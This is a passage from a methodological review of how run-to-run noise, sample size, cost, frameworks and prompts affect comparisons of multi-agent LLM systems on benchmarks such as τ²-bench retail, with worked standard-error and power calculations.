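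The same arithmetic weakens two of the paper's other claims. One is that noise from the provider's interface is at most 3 points, which is based on repeating each protocol on 30 tasks and finding gaps of 0 to 3.3 points. A gap of 3.3 points is one task out of 30. At a discordance rate of 0.32, the standard error on 30 tasks is about 10 points, so gaps of 15 points would also have been unremarkable, and finding small ones sets no firm limit. The repeats also don't isolate the interface, because they were full conversations in which the simulated customer's messages could drift.

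The authors also ran 30 airline tasks, where the first-attempt gaps were about 0, and 30 retail tasks with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they ranged from 3.3 to 20 points. They conclude that the noise depends on the domain and the model. That is probably true, but these samples are weak evidence for it, because with a standard error near 10 points, gaps of 0 and 20 could both come from the same amount of noise. The Sonnet runs show how noise can look like a gain. On the second attempt, pull passed 73% of tasks and no coordination passed 50% (uncorrected p = 0.039). On the first attempt, when there were no warnings to read, pull had scored about 17 points lower than no coordination.

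### Is there a noise floor for other studies to clear?

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the range of gaps between equivalent set-ups a noise floor, and they say any claim about coordination on this benchmark must clear it. They say it applies only to one model and one benchmark. I think the term is still misleading, because the floor isn't a fixed value even for that model and benchmark.

The 12-point upper limit for the clean contrast depends on the number of runs. With ten sweeps instead of two, and a pooled gap near zero, the limit would be about 3 points. In contrast, the range of observed gaps, from −3 to +18, can only widen with more comparisons.

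This matters for the paper's most quotable result, which compares ten published gains from multi-agent research with the paper's own figures. Seven of the gains were below 12 points, one was between 12 and 15, and two were above 15. The seven include a gain of about 6 points for AutoGen, a well-known framework for conversations between agents, and one of 1.8 points for AgentVerse, which organises agents into groups. With a 3-point limit, only three of the ten would clearly have fallen below it.

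The authors say themselves that the table is no verdict. Any of the gains may be entirely real in its original setting, with its own model, tasks and sample size, and they admit that their paper argues against exactly this kind of comparison. There are two further problems. The ten gains come from only eight papers, because two papers supply two each. One of those two is *Reflexion*, which is about a single agent that learns from its own mistakes. (One of the ten gains isn't a pass rate either. It is 1.2 points on a measure of how similar two texts are.)

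A 6-point gain on 1,000 tasks, at a discordance rate of 0.3, would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero and hard to dismiss. The same gain on 100 tasks would be about one standard error from zero. Researchers can work this out from their own paired results. They don't need to add a floor for run-to-run variance, because each task's outcome already includes the luck of the run that produced it. The ten comparisons support a more modest complaint, that a reader who sees only the headline gain can't tell which case applies.

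Borrowing a noise estimate from the same benchmark and the same agent is more defensible. To save money, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports single runs of 15 modified set-ups and judges each against the spread measured for its unmodified baseline. It states the assumption that the modification does not change the spread. That assumption can fail when a modification works, since a change in the pass rate usually changes the variance too. Spreads are also hard to estimate from a few runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from three runs is compatible with a true value between half and six times as large.

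### Counting only the runs where coordination could act

Since the first attempts only added noise to their comparison, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose coordination-active pass^k, which leaves them out. It is pass^k restricted to tasks where the shared record was not empty when the attempt began. With two attempts per task, it is the success rate on the second attempt among tasks that failed on the first. They compare two protocols on the tasks that both failed on the first attempt.

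| Contrast (second attempt, both had failed the first) | Tasks | Success rates | Passed by only one protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull vs intercept | 29 | 28% vs 28% | 5 vs 5 |
| Pull vs no coordination | 28 | 14% vs 29% | 2 vs 6 |
| Intercept vs no coordination | 35 | 20% vs 34% | 6 vs 11 |

If anything, the warnings seem to have hurt. But only 8 to 17 tasks per contrast had different outcomes, which gives a sign test little power. With eight such tasks, only a split of 8 to 0 would reach p < 0.05, and with 17 the split would have to be at least 13 to 4. The paper therefore reports that it detected no effect, and doesn't claim that the warnings are useless. It also acknowledges that the score was applied to data already collected.

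The score is sound in principle because a mechanism that is switched off can't earn credit. The overall pass rates in the first sweep show how easily it might otherwise get some. But the attempts the score keeps are still noisy. The simulated customer's messages vary on the second attempt, and dropping about 70 of 100 tasks makes chance gaps much larger in percentage terms. Using the score therefore takes a far bigger benchmark than the overall pass rate would require, or many more runs. The score also leaves out customers served correctly at the first attempt, who matter to a shop deciding whether to install the warning system.

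### Removing agents that cannot matter

Another way to compare a system with itself is to remove a part that has no influence on the score. *CausalOdyssey* did this with the three agents that run after the ranking agent in its diagnosis pipeline, all built on the open model Gemma 4 26B. One checks the top candidate, another suggests a follow-up examination and the last writes a summary for the doctor. The score is the share of patients whose correct disease is ranked first.

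The experiment removed each of these agents in turn, once with 10 candidates to rank and once with 30. None of the six changes, which ranged from −1.76 to +2.40 points on 624 patients, was statistically significant. The largest (+2.40 points, p = 0.063) came from removing the agent that writes the summary. A researcher who did not look at the order of the agents might have reported that writing summaries harms diagnosis.

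The square-root rule fits these results well. With 30 candidates and no checking agent, 57 patients had a different outcome, and the ranking agent had given different scores than before for all 57. The square root of 57 is about 7.5, so a typical chance gap would be 7 or 8 patients, or 1.2 points. The observed gap was 11. Noise is much smaller here than in the retail experiment because there are six times as many cases and only 9% of them changed.

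*CausalOdyssey* recommends that anyone who removes a component to see what it contributes should also rerun the unchanged system and publish how much its score changes. They should also check whether the component can affect the score, which would have caught this case without any reruns.

Replacing a component with an unrelated one of similar length and form can serve a similar purpose. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to fix 300 software issues, giving them an automatically generated account of how each program fails. For two of the agents, they also tried swapping in the account of a different issue from the same project, which was about as long and looked just as plausible. With the swapped account, one agent fixed 119 issues, compared with an average of 118 without any account, and the other fixed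 54, compared with about 52. With the correct account, they fixed about 198 and 173. Unlike a plain rerun, this control rules out the possibility that any extra text in the prompt would have helped.

Smytzek and colleagues also repeated their runs. The total number of issues fixed never differed by more than 7, or 2.3 points, between two identical runs. But two identical runs had different outcomes on 12 to 73 individual issues, depending on the agent and model. When one run fixed an issue and another didn't, the difference was therefore mostly due to luck.

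Scores vary less between reruns when tasks are short. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 function-calling tasks ten times at temperature 0 on each of three hosted models. In these tasks the model reads one request and writes the tool calls for it, with no simulated customer and no later turns. Depending on the model, between one and four tasks ever changed outcome, and the score gap between two reruns had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points.

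The table applies the square-root rule to these comparisons. The typical chance gap is the square root of the number of changed outcomes, as a percentage of the tasks.

| Comparison | Tasks | Different outcomes | Typical chance gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, no coordination vs intercept, first sweep | 100 | 32 | 5.7 points | 10 points |
| The same, second sweep | 100 | 26 | 5.1 points | 0 points |
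| No coordination, first vs second attempt | 100 | 32 | 5.7 points | 0 points |
| Smytzek and colleagues, least stable agent | 300 | up to 73 | up to 2.8 points | up to 1.7 points |
| *CausalOdyssey*, with vs without the checking agent | 624 | 57 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Chen and colleagues, least stable model | 150 | up to 4 | up to 1.3 points | 1.1 points (standard deviation) |

None of the observed gaps is more than twice the typical gap, so in these cases the standard formula describes the noise between equivalent set-ups quite well. The benchmarks differ in the number of tasks and how often their outcomes change. The long conversations with a simulated customer had the highest discordance rate, and the single function calls had the lowest. This fits the idea that small differences need time to grow, but the systems differ in too many other ways to prove it.

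### Where chance gaps can be larger than the formula allows

The formula assumes that chance affects each task independently, but some systems are designed to carry information from one task to the next. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) studied web agents, some of which store lessons from earlier tasks and reuse them later. If a page fails to load during an early task, such an agent may miss a lesson it would have used on many later tasks. Multi-agent systems with a memory that persists between tasks should have the same problem.

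Hajimiri and colleagues ran each set-up three times, and the extra spread doesn't show up clearly. On 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the standard deviation of the score was 1.9 points without such a memory and between 1.2 and 2.1 points with one. Three runs are too few to rule it out. They did find that, with equal numbers of steps, a plain agent could beat an agent with memory in one run and lose to it in another, so a paper based on a single run could have announced either result. (Whether the plain agent gets an equal share of computing time is a separate problem with such comparisons.)

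Averages over a few runs can also put the wrong system first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on six open models. On four of them, the best and worst agents differed by about as much as two runs of the same agent. The researchers also repeatedly drew three runs for each of two agent set-ups with the same model and compared the averages. The weaker set-up had the higher average in 28% to 44% of draws.

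Choosing a winner adds its own bias. Suppose a team tries five variants against a baseline and keeps the best. Even if all the variants are equally good, the one with the luckiest run will look like an improvement. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, estimates this lead at 2.4 points on average for five variants and 1.2 points for two. A paired test on the same runs doesn't correct for this bias unless it takes the number of variants into account. Scoring the winner on a fresh run also corrects for it, which is in effect what the second sweep did for pull.

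A gap can also be real on the benchmark's own tasks but not carry over to others. In the same study, one candidate solved 21 more runs than the baseline on 128 coding tasks, a gain of 4.1 points, or 2.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and tasks from the same project are often similar. When the test treated whole projects as the sample, the p-value was 0.04, above the study's required threshold of 0.025. The two systems very probably differ on those 128 tasks, but the evidence that they would differ on other projects is weaker. Comparisons between equivalent set-ups can't show whether a real gap would carry over, because their true gap is zero on every task.

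Finally, when a fixed threshold defines success, noise alone regularly produces apparent successes. *SPRING-5* (2026), which studies how to rewrite tool documentation so that agents use tools more efficiently, compared pieces of documentation with byte-identical copies of themselves. On one model, 11.9% of these comparisons crossed the usual threshold for improvement and 19.0% crossed the threshold for harm, so a method that did nothing would appear to help about one time in eight.

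*SPRING-5* also found that an estimate of this error based on little data can be badly wrong. For a second model, the few identical comparisons that happened to occur during the experiment gave a false-improvement rate of 0.0%, but a direct measurement gave 9.2%. The researchers had at first concluded from the 0.0% estimate that the second model was much less noisy than the first.

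## How many repeated runs are needed, and what do they cost?

The number of runs needed depends on whether the score is meant to describe only the tasks in the benchmark or also how a team of agents would handle other customers. In the second case, Miller's split of the variance implies that reruns reduce the score's uncertainty only up to a point, after which reducing it further requires more tasks.

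### Another run or another task?

Suppose a system passes task i with probability pᵢ. A single run of that task has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of k independent runs has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. Let W be the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks (the within-task variance), and let B be the variance of pᵢ from task to task (the between-task variance). The average result on a randomly drawn task then has variance B + W/k. Averaging over n such tasks divides this by n, so the variance of the benchmark score is

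B/n + W/(nk)

A new task reduces both terms, while a repeat reduces only the second.

We can estimate B and W for τ²-bench retail from the repeat in the previous section. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran their no-coordination protocol twice on 100 tasks, it passed 54 tasks each time, but 32 tasks had different outcomes between the runs. Two runs of task i differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is about half of 0.32, or 0.16. The total variance of one outcome is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25, which leaves about 0.09 for B. The table gives the resulting standard errors in points.

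| Design | Total runs | Standard error for comparable tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 200 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 400 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 3.0 | 0 |

If the tasks are fixed, the between-task variance B doesn't affect the uncertainty in the mean score, and only the total number of runs matters. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, running 200 tasks once each gives a more precise estimate than running 100 tasks twice each.

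Repeating runs can still be cheaper than adding tasks, because somebody has to write and check each new task. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, the cheapest design for a given precision uses about √(cW/B) runs per task. With the values above and c = 25, that is about seven runs.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* goes to the other extreme, with one task and 52 runs for each agent-model pair. That measures the variation on this task well, but a single task gives no way to estimate B.

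The formula also works for paired comparisons. B is then the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two systems' pass probabilities, and W is the sum of their within-task variances. For two copies of one system, B is zero, so repeats reduce the noise as well as new tasks do.

Wang compared many pairs of models question by question and found that the randomness of their answers usually added more noise to the score difference than the choice of questions did. In his example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 with one run each and no pairing. Either pairing the results by question or averaging over repeated runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

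### Sample sizes for τ²-bench retail

To plan an experiment, researchers choose the smallest true gap they want to detect and how often they want to detect it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated how many tasks are needed to meet such targets on τ²-bench retail.

| True gap | Tasks per system, unpaired | Paired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
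| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

The benchmark has only 114 public tasks by one count (115 according to its own paper), so running each system once on every task can detect only gaps of about 15 points or more.

The paired column follows from the discordance rate d and the true gap Δ:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))²/Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test misses a gap of this size one time in five. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

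The calculation assumes one run per task, independent outcomes across tasks, and a discordance rate of 0.32. That rate comes from comparing no coordination with intercept before any warning existed. Using the rate from both sweeps, 0.29, reduces the 1,003 tasks to about 910. Two designs that really differ would probably disagree on more tasks than two equivalent ones, which would increase the number of tasks needed. The table also assumes only one comparison. With a Bonferroni correction for three, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,340 tasks.

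A small benchmark also exaggerates the gaps it detects. Suppose the true gap is 5 points and a team compares the two systems on all 114 tasks. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the result will be significant only about 16% of the time. When it is significant, the observed gap must be at least 10 points, twice the true gap.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest that three paired sweeps of the 114 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point gap, since 3 × 114 exceeds the required 249. This counts every repeat as a new task, which is fine if only these tasks matter or if the true gap is the same on every task. But a coordination mechanism could help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others. Suppose its benefit averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. Even with unlimited repeats of the 114 tasks, the standard error would still be 2.8 points, and the test would detect the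 benefit less than half the time. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy plan a confirmatory test with a stronger model on at least 250 retail tasks, so they will need either to add new tasks or to repeat existing ones and accept this limitation.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) combines the two variances as B/(B + W), which is the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 1 if every task either always passes or always fails, and 0 if all tasks have the same pass probability. The two no-coordination attempts imply an ICC of roughly 0.36. Repeated runs add little when the ICC is high. When the goal is to estimate a score for comparable tasks, a second run of every task cuts the standard error by 19% at an ICC of 0.3 and by 6% at 0.77.

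In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the ICC of single agents by running each question 64 times. They used the 165 GAIA validation questions, which test reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The table gives accuracy and ICC for two models with web search.

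| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7%, ICC 0.561 | 62.3%, ICC 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2%, ICC 0.662 | 54.2%, ICC 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6%, ICC 0.304 | 44.2%, ICC 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5%, ICC 0.735 | 77.3%, ICC 0.496 |

Six other set-ups had ICCs between 0.617 and 0.713 on FRAMES. A language model graded all the answers, and the authors did not check its consistency, so some of the within-task variance may come from the grading.

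Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and say that developers who swap one agent for another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. I don't think that rule works. GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304 on Level 3 is low mainly because it fails nearly every question, which leaves little variance between questions. Its within-task variance there was about 0.04, compared with 0.08 on Level 1, where its ICC was much higher. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o and had a lower ICC. It did answer less consistently, but whether the gain in accuracy is real depends on the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

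They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates stopped changing at those counts. The estimates started too high and fell as runs were added. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Most of this decline seems to come from bias in the estimator. With few runs, chance widens the spread of observed pass rates across questions, and the estimator counts that extra spread as a difference in difficulty. This bias alone would produce an estimate of about 0.35 with eight runs.

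The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook describes the same problem in estimating how much models differ in ability, and corrects it by subtracting the average squared standard error. With a similar correction, an ICC estimated from far fewer runs should be unbiased, though less precise. The recommended numbers of runs are therefore a poor guide to how many are needed to compare two systems.

To lower the standard error, Mustahsan and colleagues advise adding tasks before runs. They calculate that, with 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Their FRAMES experiment instead used many runs on few questions because it was designed to measure consistency. GPT-4o's 3,200 runs on 50 questions gave a standard error of about 6 points, and four runs on each of 800 questions would have reduced it to about 1.5.

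Measuring dependability requires repeated runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested a product documentation search agent by running it ten times on each of 739 questions. It found the correct page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions and in at least one run for 69.4%, so only 18.5% of questions had mixed outcomes. This implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of nearly 0.8 or higher. One run per question would have estimated the average well, with a run-to-run standard deviation below 1 percentage point. But it couldn't have shown which questions the agent answers reliably, and estimating pass^10 takes at least ten runs per question.

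### What a run costs

A debate between agents costs more than the number of agents suggests, because each agent also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of single-agent samples that use as many tokens as one debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the other agents' messages from the previous round. If r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes itself (the rest is the prompt), the equivalent number of samples is

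KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the calls to the model. The second counts the messages that agents read. Each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages in each of the T − 1 rounds after the first. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples. Ten agents would need 65, more than three times as many. If the five agents debate for three rounds instead, the total is 35 samples, or 52.5 if the framework resends every earlier message in each round.

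The formula counts tokens rather than money. If a provider charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, the five-agent debate costs about as much as 13 single samples, because most of the extra tokens are input. The formula also leaves out tool results, which can make up much of a run that uses tools.

Costs vary widely even when agents don't communicate with one another. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times each on six benchmarks. The best, a search method called FoA, scored 0.45 on average and cost tens of times as much as asking for an answer directly, which scored 0.13. Another search method cost more than ten times as much as the direct answer and scored only 0.09. The cost of the same method also varied between runs, so a budget needs some margin. When Mustahsan and colleagues tested a "deep research"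 agent, which carries out long web searches, they cut the number of runs per question from 64 to 8 because of the expense.

We can estimate the cost of comparing two agents from the coding experiment of Bjarnason and colleagues, in which 60,000 single-agent runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps of the 500 tasks, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine sweeps per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine sweeps for each of two agents require 9,000 runs and about 3.8 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, detecting a 2-point improvement would cost about $3,800, and a 1-point improvement about $15,000.

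If both systems were teams that used 20 times as many tokens per task, the 2-point comparison would cost about $77,000. This estimate assumes that the teams' scores vary as much between sweeps as the single agents' did. The comparison would also apply only to these 500 tasks, because the standard deviation between sweeps doesn't include the variance between tasks.

### Ways to save runs

Pairing requires no extra runs once both systems have attempted the same tasks. For a 10-point gap on τ²-bench retail, it reduces the number of tasks needed from 388 to 249. The reduction is specific to each pair of systems, so it can't be shown on a leaderboard as one error bar per system.

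Researchers can also stop early when the result is clear, but they need a stricter threshold if they check the result more than once. A team that tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p < 0.05, will find a difference between two identical systems about 14% of the time. Requiring p < 0.016 at every check lowers this to 5%. Experiments that stop early also tend to overestimate the gap between systems, because stopping is more likely when chance has inflated the measured gap.

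Another approach is to give more runs to tasks with mixed outcomes and fewer to tasks that seem settled. For a fixed set of tasks, the best number of runs for task i is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is its probability of passing, so a task that always passes or always fails needs none. But such tasks are hard to recognise from a few runs. A task that fails only occasionally may well pass the first few times, and a researcher who then stops testing it will miss the failures.

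Some tasks also give more information than others about a system's ability. In the model that the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook uses, a task contributes information in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of passing. Twenty tasks that a system passes half the time therefore provide about as much information as 105 that it passes 95% of the time. A subset of the more informative tasks can be much cheaper to run, but its raw pass rate no longer estimates the pass rate on the full benchmark. The subset also goes out of date, because it can't distinguish between systems that pass nearly all of its tasks.

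Replaying from a saved state avoids repeating the same early steps. The framework saves the full state of a run at some point, such as just after the planner has given its instructions, and then continues from there several times. This would have suited the experiment by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, in which each protocol made its own first attempts even though the protocols were equivalent at that stage. They could have made one set of 100 first attempts and continued the 46 or so failures under each of the three protocols. That would have taken about 240 runs instead of 600, and every comparison would have covered all 46 failures, compared with 28 to 35 in the actual experiment.

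Replay does not measure the variation that arises before the saved point. Suppose half of a planner's instructions lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The system succeeds on half of its runs, but replays from a single saved state will succeed either about 90% or about 10% of the time. Replay also misses any effect a mechanism has on earlier steps, for example if agents take more risks when told that failures are recorded.

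The largest savings come from not running the worker agents at all. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests only the plan for dividing up the work. The benchmark starts with a network of 10 to 1,000 subtasks, showing which ones need results from others. A language model assigns the subtasks to agents and decides how much of each result to pass on. A simulator then works through the network, starting each subtask when its agent is free and the results it needs are ready. The subtask's quality is the geometric mean of the quality of those results, and it falls further if the agent has to compress its notes to fit its memory limit. If the plan omits a needed result, the simulator halves that result's quality. A subtask that needs two perfect results and receives only one therefore has a quality of √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. The final score averages quality, speed and token efficiency.

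The simulator always gives the same plan the same score. It used 1.3% as many tokens as real agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and took 10.3% as long. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.816 between its scores and the quality of the real agents' work, but they tested only six models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.98. Without one of those models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, the correlation drops to 0.42.

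A simulator like this seems useful for discarding bad plans without real runs, and for measuring how much a model's plans vary from one request to the next. Measuring how much the finished work varies would still take real runs, because the simulator leaves out misread messages, tool failures and workers' mistakes.

### How many runs do researchers use?

There appears to be no systematic survey of how many runs multi-agent papers use. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most researchers run an agent once per task and that papers too rarely state the number of runs, but they don't give a count. Liu and colleagues report using five repeats per condition in most experiments and 8 or 24 in some. Their repeats count as new tasks in the variance formula because the tasks changed each time. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market of LLM agents, used ten runs per condition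 by default and five for its robustness checks. Agents in one simulated market affect one another, so the whole market is the unit to repeat, and adding agents to it doesn't increase the sample size.

Whether five or ten sweeps are enough depends on the size of the benchmark. With the variance estimated above, three sweeps per system on 100 retail tasks would detect a gap of about 9 points with 80% power. Five sweeps would detect a gap of about 7 points, and ten would detect about 5. These figures apply only to those 100 tasks.

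## How much do prompts, frameworks and baselines change the result?

Repeating a run with the same prompt and framework can't show how much the score depends on either. If a team of agents passes 60% of tasks with one wording of the planner's instructions and 50% with another, a researcher who uses only the first wording won't see the 10-point difference.

### Crossing the settings

A crossed design runs every combination of the settings. With three models, three frameworks and three prompts there are 27 combinations, and we can write each score as

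score = overall mean + model effect + framework effect + prompt effect + interactions + noise

An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a framework helps one model and hinders another. Researchers need at least two runs of each combination of factors to tell interactions from noise.

The design needs relatively few sweeps because each one counts towards all three comparisons. With two sweeps per combination, each framework's average rests on 18 sweeps. If a single sweep has a standard deviation of 4 points, as on the 100 retail tasks, the run-to-run noise in that average is 4/√18, or about 0.9 points.

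Evaluators can also treat prompts like tasks, as a sample from the many wordings a competent person might have written. If scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, twelve sweeps with one wording estimate the average over all wordings with a standard error of 5.1 points. The standard error falls to 2.8 points with three sweeps of each of four wordings, and to 1.8 points with one sweep of each of twelve.

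### Frameworks and models together

*MASEval* tested every combination of three similarly priced models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex), but did not vary prompts separately. The tasks came from six domains, two from each of three benchmarks, which cover business tasks, resistance to attacks by another agent, and joint research and bargaining. The team structure, tools and judge stayed the same, but each framework kept its own default system prompts and ways of presenting tools and handling errors.

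Within one framework, the best model scored an average of 14.2 points higher than the worst. Switching frameworks changed the score by an average of 12.4 points. The travel tasks in the business benchmark give an example of the differences included in these averages. Scores are the percentage of goals met.

| Framework | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
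| smolagents | 84.0 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 78.1 |
| LangGraph | 85.8 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| LlamaIndex | 74.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Average | 81.5 | 63.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 |

The choice of framework matters a good deal, but much of its effect depends on the model. Moving from LlamaIndex to smolagents raises Haiku's score by 31 points but lowers GPT-5-mini's by 11. Differences between the models' averages account for 42% of the variation among these nine scores, and differences between the frameworks' averages for only 13%. The remaining 45% comes from particular combinations of model and framework and from noise. Across all six domains, the best and worst frameworks differ by 8.5 points in average score, and the best and worst models by 11.8.

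*MASEval* reports one score per combination and doesn't give the number of repeats, so its data can't separate interactions from noise. Noise also inflates both headline ranges. If the noise were as large as on the retail tasks, three identical set-ups would differ by about 7 points from best to worst on average. Haiku's 31-point gap is far too large to be explained by noise of that size, but many of the smaller gaps could be.

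The traces directly show one interaction between framework and model. The smolagents framework requires the model to call a tool at every step, so GPT-5-mini asked the simulated customer one question after another. The benchmark allows five such questions, after which the tool returned the error "max turns reached". GPT-5-mini misread the error and retried the same call up to 23 times with the question reworded. The other models didn't do this, and neither did GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks.

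This clash mainly wasted tokens. GPT-5-mini often reached its goals eventually, but it used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. Its travel score was only a point lower in smolagents than in LangGraph, and it did best on the mortgage tasks in smolagents, with 85.8% against 73.7% and 76.7% in the other two frameworks. A framework can therefore make an agent behave badly without much effect on its pass rate.

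### Changing one part of a framework at a time

A framework combines many decisions, so a difference in results between two frameworks doesn't show which decision caused it. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) introduces MAFBench, a test suite that changes one part of a framework while keeping the model and task fixed.

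Orogat and colleagues also tested the effect of planning. The CrewAI framework can ask the model for a plan in a fixed format before it starts work. They compared this with no plan and with a free-text plan, using ten models on school maths, common-sense questions and 100 harder maths problems. On the common-sense questions, the small model Qwen-7B scored 69.9% with no plan, 74.0% with a free-text plan and 37.6% with CrewAI's format. It broke the format on 41% of these questions, so the framework couldn't read the plan. The newest models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, never broke the format, and neither kind of plan changed their scores much.

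Orogat and colleagues conclude that, for models below the frontier, formatting failures are the main cause of the lost accuracy. That fits the small models but not GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on the harder maths problems fell from 86% to 60% even though it never broke the format. Something else about CrewAI's planning step must have lowered its accuracy, since it still scored 84% with a free-text plan. These drops are too large to be noise, because accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points when Orogat and colleagues repeated this part of the study five times with four of the models.

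They ran most other configurations only once. They also tested different communication networks, with up to 100 agents that had to coordinate by messaging their neighbours. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only the fully connected network succeeded consistently. When agents had to pair up, the fully connected network scored 0.24 with 50 agents, while a network with a few well-connected hubs scored 0.68.

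However, those two scores also came from different numbers of rounds. For large groups, the number of rounds depended on how many steps a message needs to cross the network, so the fully connected agents had 3 rounds to find partners and the agents in the hub network had 11. The low score could be due to having fewer rounds rather than to the connections. Settings in a multi-agent system often depend on each other, which makes it hard to change only one at a time.

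The method also can't detect interactions between the parts it varies. If a strict message format hurts performance only when agents also have long histories to read, tests that change the format and the history separately will miss the effect.

Format errors can prevent a multi-agent team from being formed at all. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reimplemented more than 20 published methods and checked each one step by step against the original code. One was AgentVerse, in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of general knowledge questions and 57% on maths problems. A benchmark that counts these errors as wrong answers will make collaboration look worse than it is, although a user of the system would also get no answer.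 Judging by the results for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, this problem has probably shrunk since.

### Rewording the prompt

None of these studies rewords a team's role descriptions, stopping rule and message format while keeping everything else fixed, which would be the most direct test of prompts. The closest results come from single agents, and they are mixed.

In one test, Orogat and colleagues gave a LangGraph agent a tool for looking up prices and asked it to plan a trip. When told the tool was optional, GPT-4o-mini never called it and produced no valid plan. When told the tool was the way to get prices, it called the tool and completed the task. Claude Opus 5 used the tool with either wording. A comparison of the two models would therefore depend on how the researcher worded the instructions.

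Role labels made almost no difference in another of their tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote machine-learning programs for five datasets after being told it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or given no role. Across these prompts, the programs' scores stayed within about a point of each other on every dataset. Step-by-step expert instructions raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100) from about 42 to at least 96 on one dataset and from about 65 to about 95 on another, but these instructions add knowledge as well as changing the wording.

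The conclusion that labels don't matter looks less secure when the agent has a tool that describes the dataset. With that tool, F1 on one dataset was 62.0 with no label, 75.9 for the "engineer" and 78.6 for the "researcher". Repeated runs would have shown whether labels do matter when the agent has more to decide, or whether single runs on this dataset vary by more than 15 points.

An added instruction can also help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried asking a single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before it answered. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 500 thinking tokens, this lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0% on FRAMES and raised it from 39.1% to 42.3% on MuSiQue. (MuSiQue, like FRAMES, asks questions that require combining several facts.)

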